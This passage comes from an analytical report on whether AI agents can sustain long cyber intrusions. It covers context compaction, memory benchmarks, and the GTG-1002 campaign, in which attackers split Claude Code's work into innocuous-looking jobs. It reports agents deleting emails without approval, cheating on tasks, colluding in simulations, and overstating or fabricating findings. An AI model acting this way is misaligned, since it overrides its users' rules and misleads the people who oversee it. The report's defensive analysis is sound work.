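Suppose again that a campaign takes 300 steps and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of raising an alert. An agent takes one step a minute and needs five hours, while a human team takes one step every ten minutes and needs 50 hours. Both work without a break. The table shows how often each finishes before defenders remove it from the network.

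| Time from alert to response | Agent | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 55% | 24% |
| 5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 46% |

An agent's clumsiness matters little if defenders take a working day to respond to alerts. This may describe many current attacks. Help Net Security reports that, according to Google's analysts, the agent frameworks criminals now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

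Speed helps less if it makes the agent careless. If hurrying triples the risk to 1.5 per cent a step, the agent finishes 3 per cent of the time against a one-hour response and 16 per cent against a three-hour one, both worse than the slower team. It still always finishes against a five-hour response. So hurrying helps when it lets the agent finish the whole campaign before the defenders respond, and can backfire when it doesn't. Automated defences that respond within seconds would remove the advantage.

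The argument also covers only mistakes that trigger alerts. Slow defenders don't help an agent that crashes the one server it needs or loses its only password. The argument is also limited to goals that an attacker can reach in one burst, such as copying a database or locking up files for ransom. The Triton attackers apparently wanted to hold the refinery's safety controllers until a moment they chose, and an attacker who wants to stop Northmoor's pumps on a particular date has to remain unnoticed until then, however fast it works.

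## How do AI agents lose track of their own work?

An attacker who waits months for a chosen date must still know, when it arrives, which passwords work and what the plan was. An ordinary office task shows how an agent can lose that knowledge. Suppose Northmoor asks an agent to move its 600-file billing program to a new database, a job that takes three weeks. On the first morning, the manager adds that the agent must not touch the table of disputed bills, because a court case depends on it.

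### A migration that goes wrong

On day 2 the agent's history outgrows its context window, so the harness replaces it with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model. Suppose the old database writes dates with the day first, and the summary mentions only that the agent has started converting dates. The summary could be the same if the database put the month first, so nobody can tell from it which format applies. *KVMem* (2026) uses this argument to show that a lossy summary isn't guaranteed to keep what later steps need unless its writer knows those needs in advance.

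On day 5 the agent asks a helper agent to convert 40 files and run the tests. It doesn't mention that the payroll system also reads three of the files, which it had learned that morning. The helper converts all 40, the tests pass, and it returns a short report. Payroll breaks the following Friday, and neither agent's record shows why.

An agent can lose track of its work when it records a mistake in its notes, because every later session begins with those notes. For example, a test fails on day 9 because of a wrong currency setting, but the agent blames the network in its notes and then spends two days retrying connections. During an intrusion, an invented finding, such as a password that never existed, can persist in the same way. Rereading the notes doesn't help, because errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026).

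By day 16 the agent still has the instruction to finish the migration but has lost the rule about disputed bills. It notices one table left in the old database and moves it. Its goal has drifted, even though the project is going very well as measured by files converted.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) has an agent compact its own history and then tests whether it can finish the task. Agents that lose progress often repeat work until they exhaust their budget. This loss is easier to spot than some others because a manager would see the spending on the bill.

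### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects performance on long tasks, such as reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding a program from scratch. They used one harness throughout and varied how long the history could grow before the harness compacted it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

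The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on the paper-reproduction task when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

Salle and colleagues think compaction did little harm to the newer models partly because the tasks have a fixed goal and the agent can reread its work from files. But rules about how to work often exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped 0.92 of them on average. The tenth dropped 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions were to keep constraints in the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80 per cent of its summaries.

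Later summaries drop a smaller share of the remaining rules, though. A rule had about a 69 per cent chance of surviving the first summary. If every later summary had dropped rules at the same rate, only about 3 per cent would have survived ten summaries, but about 36 per cent did. A rule that survives one summary is probably more likely to survive the next.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, containing 269 user instructions. Compaction lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If intrusions follow this pattern, the agent at Northmoor would usually remember its goal of reaching the pumps, but would be much more likely to forget that one payroll machine set off an alarm and is best left alone. A company's own security-testing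 agent could likewise forget which systems it was told are out of bounds.

Salle and colleagues found that agents on the program-rebuilding task started cheating before the first compaction, so forgotten rules can't explain when the cheating started. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that compaction can lead agents to break rules. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those.

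In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such rules on average. Current agents probably keep more, because the tests mostly used small open-weight models, and two of the methods, which kept almost no rules, did not use a language model to write a summary. In the real coding sessions, which used Anthropic's Claude Code, 81 per cent of the instructions survived.

### Early guesses that stick

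An agent can also make mistakes when it has the whole history available. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of skills such as programming and arithmetic and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on every instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

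The models averaged about 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces. Across models and tasks, the average loss was 39 per cent of the original score. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95 per cent of their score.

The models' best runs got slightly worse, with the 90th-percentile score falling by 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then building on their own wrong answers. Two messages were enough to cause the problem, and the two reasoning models in the sample did no better than the rest.

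Newer models do only slightly better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, then levelled off at around 60. That looks more like a single early loss than a steady decline, though later questions in a medical conversation may also be harder.

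Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants, and report that correcting for this recovers much of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that in systems that search documents, some of the loss came from rewording the question. The loss matters less for intrusions if misjudged intent is the main cause, because an intruder's operator can state the full goal at the start. It matters more if the cause is that models cling to early guesses, because an intruder discovers a network piece by piece. However, an intruding agent can check its guesses by inspecting the network, which Laban's models couldn't do.

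### Running a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to be easy at every step and hard only because it was long. Their agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock by email, set prices and sent a helper agent to fill the machine. It saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history but could store notes without limit. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

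Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, the agent acted as if an order had already arrived and sent the helper to stock products that weren't there. It also misremembered the rules and concluded that the business was about to fail. It announced that it was closing, and when it found that the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

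Every model had runs that collapsed, and these runs rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone might not have prevented them.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Newer models earn much more. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where three models ran competing machines. That isn't directly comparable with Sonnet's $2,218 because the scoring and rules have changed, but an agent that gave up after 18 days could hardly have earned $11,182.

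Progress isn't steady, however. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a short post by Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. The post also describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than earlier Claude models, so it may have earned less because it bargained less aggressively rather than because it lost track of its work.

Agents have had more trouble running real shops. Futurism describes two agents that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. They began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

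### Random failures and consistent ones

An AI agent can make the same mistake every time or fail differently each time. To separate these problems, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same over repeated runs, and variance, the part that changes. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. For numerical answers scored by squared error, that is variance / (bias² + variance).

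Suppose ten files in the migration still need converting. An agent that reports 13 every time has an incoherence of 0. If it reports 7 in half its runs and 13 in the others, its average is correct, all of its error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. If it reports 10 half the time and 16 the other half, the squared bias and the variance are both 9, so its incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others. If failures also become more incoherent over time in intrusions, a system that fails after weeks of work is more likely to have drifted off task than to have consistently pursued the wrong goal. That would make a long, deliberate campaign by a misaligned AI less likely, though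 an agent that drifted off task could still do damage if it had access to a control network.

However, incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance falls from 9 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but its total error drops from 18 to 5. Random errors are also the easiest to remove by voting among several copies, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. The paper dates from January 2026, before today's leading models were released.

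Evidence on whether newer models are more reliable is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found only a small improvement. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models five times per task and found that newer ones succeeded more consistently on five of six benchmarks.

The difference may come partly from how the two groups define consistency. Rabanser and colleagues' score counts constant failure as perfect consistency, so a newer model can score lower by succeeding on some runs of a task that older models always failed. McFadyen and colleagues count only tasks that a model has solved in at least two runs, which leaves out most of the tasks that the model consistently fails. Their measure is more relevant to an intruder, because an intruder gains nothing from failing consistently.

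### How much the remedies help

Researchers have measured several remedies, mostly on one or two models each.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating a rule after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions in which the agent deleted emails without approval | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Storing the user's rules separately from the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Rules still present after compaction | 17% | Over 90% |
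| Repeating all instructions in a final message (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o's score on instructions given in pieces | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| Saving the full history to a file (Salle and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers | 0.38 | About 0.24 |

The remedies that work best are simple. A harness can copy the user's rules into a separate list and add it to every summary, so the agent never has to judge which rules matter. This works only for important facts that are recognisable as rules from the start. It fails for a fact like the file server's Sunday restart, which looks unimportant on day 3. Repeating everything in a final message recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but this was possible only because the experimenters knew which message would be the last.

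Saving the whole history made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. Written notes may not help an agent remember its work either. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never read one back, though writing them may have helped it think.

An agent that does use its notes may damage them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over 20 interactions, through rare but severe errors that a user could easily miss. If that rate continued, about 24 per cent of a file would be intact after 100 interactions. An agent's notes would probably degrade more slowly, because they are simpler than a crystallography file or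 a musical score. An append-only log avoids the problem because the agent can't rewrite old entries.

Compaction can also help an agent. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, it raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points, though the agents tested made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls with it. But it hurt some weaker agents, and among those that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 per cent.

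There is much less evidence on splitting the work between a planner and several workers. *Slipstream* (2026) mentions this as a way to slow the growth of the history, but Salle and colleagues leave a comparison with compaction to future work. Researchers are starting to study what agents lose in handovers, and *The Agent Board* (2026) lists a benchmark called Handoff Debt that measures how much a coding agent has to rediscover when it takes over an interrupted task.

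### Long runs and long waits

McFadyen and colleagues have the best evidence that recent agents can stay on task for a long time. They gave agents budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run and compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still solving more challenges as they approached the 50-million-token cap.

They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget. If agents deteriorated badly as they worked, fresh starts should help a lot. On two software benchmarks and one advanced mathematics benchmark, the ten shorter runs scored only 3 to 6 points higher, and newer models benefited less than older ones. On the mathematics benchmark, which had only 12 problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one long run.

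However, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and in the hacking tests the agent learned as soon as it had succeeded. An agent that found the answer and then went off course was therefore not penalized. On a set of medical questions, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. Every run used compaction, so the results can't show how much it hurt performance.

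Tens of millions of tokens is also less work than it sounds, because the total counts the history again at every call. Suppose the history averages 70,000 tokens, roughly halfway between a fresh summary and the 130,000-token limit. A total of 100 million tokens then allows about 1,400 calls. If each call adds 2,000 new tokens, the run produces less than 3 million tokens of new text and compacts its history about 24 times.

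At one action a minute, the 60 hours of active work in the Northmoor intrusion would take 3,600 calls, or about two and a half runs of that size. Three weeks of round-the-clock work would take about 30,000 calls, more than 20 times one such run. So existing tests are fairly close in length to a small campaign with long pauses, but far shorter than a continuous one.

They are much further away in calendar time. *The Agent Board* cites 46 command-line tasks on which reported runs averaged 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes. At that speed, an agent would use 100 million tokens in about 15 hours, roughly the time the faster model needed to break into Zero Energy. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took 5 to 10 real hours.

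An agent can lose details each time its context is compacted, however much time passes between compactions, and a pause causes no compactions. An agent that sleeps for a month therefore has fewer chances to lose details than one that works through it, and a human team would forget more than the sleeping agent over the same break.

The agent would still have to check which of its old notes were true. Vending-Bench 2 tests only a little of that, through deliveries that arrive late or not at all. *The Agent Board* proposes WaitBench, a benchmark for long-running coordination, but so far it is a design with pilots of three kinds of scenario.

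## What does an intruder learn about a network over time, and can an agent learn it?

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, the head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, gave a public talk called *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016) on how to defend against hackers like his own. His main advice was that defenders should know every device and technology in their networks. He said his staff often knew networks "better than the people who designed and run them", The Register (2016) reported. He explained this by saying "We put the time in", according to Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, a copy of Wired's report.

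Nobody outside the unit can check this, and Joyce was trying to spur defenders to act. Wired also notes that he left out some of the NSA's special techniques, including one that the NSA and the British agency GCHQ used to break into the telecom company Belgacom. So knowledge may be only part of why the unit succeeded. The claim is still worth testing, because if a network takes months to learn, an agent can't skip those months just by working faster.

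### Five kinds of knowledge

An intruder who wants to stop the pumps at Northmoor needs several kinds of knowledge. Documents cover part of each kind, and the rest takes time to learn.

| Kind | What the intruder needs to know | Possible written source | What only time reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of systems | Which machines exist, and which can reach the pumps | Network diagrams, configuration files | Laptops that connect only now and then |
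| Access | Who may log in where | The directory of accounts | Which rights people actually use |
| Normal activity | Which logins and transfers are routine | Old logs | Monthly and yearly jobs |
| Staff habits | Who handles alarms, and who is away | Calendars, rotas, email | How people react in practice |
| Physical process | What happens to the water when a pump stops | Manuals, stored sensor readings | Behaviour in unusual conditions |

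An intruder needs time to map a network because diagrams go out of date and rarely cover everything. Wired's report mentions heating and cooling systems as unexpected ways in. Access rights are easier to learn, but a list of who may log in doesn't show who normally does. Defenders found CISA's red team on an important server because the team had used a stolen key at times when that key wasn't normally used.

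Staff habits matter because people decide whether to act on an alert. The hackers in the Bangladesh theft benefited from weekends in both Dhaka and New York, whether or not they planned to. The physical process is probably the hardest part to learn remotely. For example, a pump failure that is a nuisance in a wet March might cause a water shortage in a dry August.

### Skill and notes

Human operators keep much of this in their heads. They also get better with practice, so someone who has explored ten company networks finds their way around the eleventh faster without looking anything up. Colleagues fill in what one person forgets. But people still make memory mistakes, and the Bangladesh hackers apparently confused one victim's credentials with another's.

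*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides a learner into model weights (θ) and everything stored outside them (s), such as notes and reusable instructions. Experience can change either part, but in a deployed agent normally only s changes. An agent in its tenth week at Northmoor therefore has the same underlying skill as on its first day, plus a longer set of notes.

According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), developers store an agent's experience outside the model's weights partly because changing the weights often costs too much. An agent can also inspect and edit its stored experience, which people can't do with their habits, and a hundred copies of the agent can share one store. The store also survives when the agent's context is compacted.

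For each action, an agent has to reread whatever information about the network it needs. Suppose a map of Northmoor's 400 machines takes up 40,000 tokens. If the agent keeps the whole map in context for the 3,600 actions of the intrusion, it reads 144 million tokens of map. If it looks up only 1,000 tokens each time, it reads 3.6 million, but it has to choose the right part of the map to look up.

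*Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a system of the second kind. One agent adds each newly discovered machine or service to a graph, and later queries the graph for the agent that plans the next steps. Real attackers have used ARTEX, a similar framework whose agents share a graph, but its planning agents still processed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

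An attacker with enough money could train an agent's weights instead of leaving them fixed. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) points out that an agent trained by trial and error suits an attacker who can rehearse repeatedly on a copy of the target. This training would put knowledge of the network into the agent's weights, but the attacker would first need to know the network well enough to copy it.

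### The same jobs with and without memory

Researchers can measure how much memory helps an agent by running it through a series of related jobs twice, once keeping its memory between jobs and once starting fresh on each. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) did this for six kinds of work, including querying an unfamiliar database, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each series has a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by doing the work.

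Their measure of learning is the gain from memory divided by the largest gain possible:

(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has gained 20 of a possible 80 points, or 25 per cent. By this measure, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, gained 25.4 per cent. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it had to rely on its own notes.

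Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that keeping the full history beats purpose-built memory systems. One such system, ACE, cut GPT-5.4's gain from 20.1 to 8.6 per cent and cost more than three times as much to run, but another, Mem0, matched the full history at the same cost. An intruding agent couldn't keep the full history for long, because it would outgrow the context window.

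The agents improved clearly at sales forecasting but barely improved at poker or at a task based on medical studies, where Asawa and colleagues suspect that coincidental patterns misled them.

Newer models seem to learn far more. For *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated applications, including a cinema booking system, a hospital appointment system and a platform for running software on many servers. Each has 16 to 32 tasks that depend on the same facts about where things are and which rules apply. The table shows five of the 20 models they tested. The fourth column applies Asawa and colleagues' formula to the average scores.

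| Model | Score without memory | Score with memory | Share of possible gain | Score on first task after a change | Updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 75% | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 70% | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 68% | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 53% | 38.2 | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 15% | 12.4 | 12.9% |

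GPT-5.4 was tested in both experiments. It achieved 15 per cent of the possible gain here, compared with 20 per cent with its full history in *Continual Learning Bench*. This suggests that the tasks were about equally hard to learn from and that much of the difference comes from the newer models. The comparison is rough because the software around the model differed and GPT-5.4's near-zero score without memory is odd.

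These scores probably exaggerate how much an intruder would gain from notes. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents too few queries and actions to rediscover everything for each task. Without that limit, an agent with no memory could have looked everything up again and done better. A real intruder is limited instead by the risk of being noticed, which grows with each extra lookup.

Correct notes also don't guarantee success. GPT-5.4 correctly recorded about 48 per cent of the facts about how the applications were organised but scored only 15. Huang and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed a request even when their notes contained everything it required.

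### Learning within one long job

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of single jobs that last for hours, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks with a 12-hour budget for each. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six fresh two-hour runs scored 36.1.

That seems to contradict McFadyen and colleagues, who found that several short runs did slightly better than a long one. The most likely explanation is the scoring. *EdgeBench* awards partial credit for work that an agent can keep improving, such as a program or a data analysis, so a fresh start loses progress. This scoring also makes the result weaker evidence of learning, because some of the 6.9 points may come from half-finished work in the agent's files rather than from what it had understood. For an intruder, the half-finished work would include the machines it already controls.

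Averaged over many tasks, the scores in *EdgeBench* follow a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent would reach, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β determines how steep the rise is. With β = 1, the agent reaches two-thirds of S_max at twice t_mid and 91 per cent at ten times t_mid. So most of the learning happens early, and extra weeks would add little. The fit held for runs of up to 72 hours, though the 72-hour test covered only 18 tasks and two models.

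The curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, whereas an intruder can lose progress. The agents also received detailed feedback on their attempts. In one task, an agent submitted 224 attempts, 27 of which noticeably improved its best score. An intruder at Northmoor would get much less information, and Northmoor might respond after a few dozen failures.

There is less evidence from hacking itself. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.2 took over four machines instead of three on GOAD, a practice Windows network, when it was given a memory system. It still had the credentials that the fourth machine required. Better tools alone made no difference there. One extra machine is weak evidence, and the gain came from memory within a single attack rather than from returning to a familiar network.

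Experience can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repaired code over 12 rounds. An agent that stored lessons separately for each type of task scored 0.055 higher on average than one that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no updates at all. An agent that attacks 20 companies could have the same problem if it applies what it learned about one company's habits to another.

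### Notes that go out of date

Huang and colleagues also changed their applications 26 times without telling the agents. They moved files, altered rules or withdrew permissions. On the first task after a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.1, well below its average of 77.5. That is still above its average of 25.9 without memory, although the tasks differ.

The agents were slow to correct their notes. After that first task, no model had recorded more than 37.6 per cent of what had changed. Huang and colleagues also examined 487 cases in which an agent had known the old facts correctly. In these cases, the agents' notes contained 21 per cent of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65 per cent after the fourth. Over the same period, the agents kept about 90 per cent of the facts that were still true.

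Some of this delay is reasonable, because an agent can't record a change before a task reveals it. Asawa and colleagues tested models on a database task in which a migration renamed tables and reformatted columns halfway through. More worryingly, the models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists outdated information among the main difficulties for agents in long deployments.

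How much this matters depends on how quickly a network changes, and some parts change very slowly. Help Net Security reports that in October 2026, a Chinese-linked group gave its agent a Greek government body's directory export from 2022, and the agent used the authentication keys in it to read mailboxes. Keys can therefore still work after four years, but we can't tell from this case how often they do, and reports of intrusions seldom mention the old passwords that failed.

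An agent can also store facts that last longer. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* describes agents that reason about roles, such as "the server that checks logins", instead of particular addresses. A note about a role would still be useful if Northmoor renumbered its machines, but it wouldn't help if Northmoor changed who is allowed to use the server.

### Is familiarity the bottleneck?

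In RangeBench, fuller information raised the best model's success rate from 15.4 to 55.7 per cent. Most of that gain came from details of the weak points, and little came from the map of the network that Jiang and colleagues supplied. An intruder doesn't need months of observation to find that a program is out of date, so the result supports Joyce less strongly than the overall gain suggests.

Agents can also quickly learn what is written down about a network. In a campaign against educational institutions that Kaspersky investigated, the attackers spent about a day on manual reconnaissance and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it mapped the victim's Windows network in about five hours, and within three to four days the attackers had its administrators' accounts. They exported a database, which did not require knowing when staff took holidays.

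Current attack agents seem poorly suited to patiently learning what is normal on a network, which generally requires an intruder to interact with very little. Like Google's analysts, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers agentic attack tools fast but noisy, and it wrote in November 2026 that they interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The noise may reflect how people have built the tools more than what the models can do, and the agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

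Most tests can't show whether an agent can learn about a network over time, because nothing happens in them while the agent waits. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* defines a conventional range as one that changes only in response to the participant. An agent therefore learns nothing new by watching such a range for a week.

The closest available test is a radio task in *Continual Learning Bench*. An agent receives 90 successive scans of a band of frequencies and has to keep a list of every transmitter, including those that have gone silent. This is one of the two tasks in which the agents learned most clearly. So agents can learn about an environment from repeated observation, at least when the test supplies each observation and scores their answers.

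Working faster doesn't let an intruder see scheduled events sooner. An intruder who spends ten days in Northmoor's network is certain to see a weekly backup at least once, but has a 43 per cent chance of seeing it twice and so learning that it is weekly. The intruder has a 33 per cent chance of seeing a monthly payroll run and about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a yearly test of the emergency pumps. Over 180 days, the intruder would see every payroll run but would still miss the yearly test about half the time.

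Reading old records can replace much of the watching. An agent that finds two years of logs can review roughly 24 payroll runs in an afternoon. If Northmoor deletes its logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, the agent can still find three payroll runs, but has only a 25 per cent chance of finding a record of the yearly test.

Knowledge that takes months to gather matters little to a thief who wants a database, because an agent that maps the network in five hours already knows most of what it needs. It matters more to someone who wants to cause a water shortage. An agent that arrives in September and reads the last 90 days of sensor readings learns how Northmoor's pumps cope with a dry summer. One that arrives in March learns about the winter, and unless the utility has kept older readings, even a faster model would have to wait until August to learn about the summer.

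## How often do AI agents report credentials and findings that do not exist?

An AI agent may record a password that doesn't work, or mistake a public document for a secret one, and then plan around the error weeks later. Accounts of real intrusions include examples of such errors but rarely give totals. The best figures come from an authorised test on a university network in 2025. Researchers rejected 6 of the 22 findings from the best agent system as invalid, compared with 1 of 71 from human professionals. The agents used models now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

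### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

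The attackers built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small jobs for helper agents, such as testing a credential or extracting data. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. The framework tracked each attack's state across sessions spanning several days. Claude also wrote files listing the services, credentials and data it had found. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams.

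Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. They approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore did between 1 and 14 per cent of the work in these examples, measured by time.

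Claude gave the operators some false reports, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic writes in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", while the announcement mentions only occasional errors. Neither document gives a count, so the rate of fabrication can't be calculated from them.

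Anthropic concludes that the attackers had to validate every result carefully, and it considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the operators making four to six decisions per campaign, since Claude catalogued hundreds of services at some targets. The operators may have checked more than that count suggests, or they may have accepted many claims unchecked. Claude also checked some results itself by trying stolen credentials on the victims' systems and confirming exploits through callbacks, in which the target machine contacts a server the attackers control.

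### How much did Claude do on its own?

Several outside researchers doubted the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, who sees the invented credentials as evidence that people had to correct the model. She considers the operation closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was worried by the largely self-driven coordination.

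Others objected that nobody could check the story. Companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none and didn't name the hacking tools the group used, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", as quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

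Anthropic's evidence that Claude worked autonomously is mostly the pace of the work. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. Claude also read far more text than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a person.

The pace rules out a person typing each command, but it is weak evidence of who made the choices, because a simple script that feeds thousands of stolen files to a model would produce the same pattern. The number of messages the operators sent, and how often those messages changed Claude's course, would be much better evidence, and Anthropic presumably has that information. Until it publishes more, the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the case is good evidence that a model can carry out most of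 an intrusion's steps between human approvals.

### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

The best figures come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. This one targeted the network of a large research university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours on it. Everyone started with an ordinary student's access.

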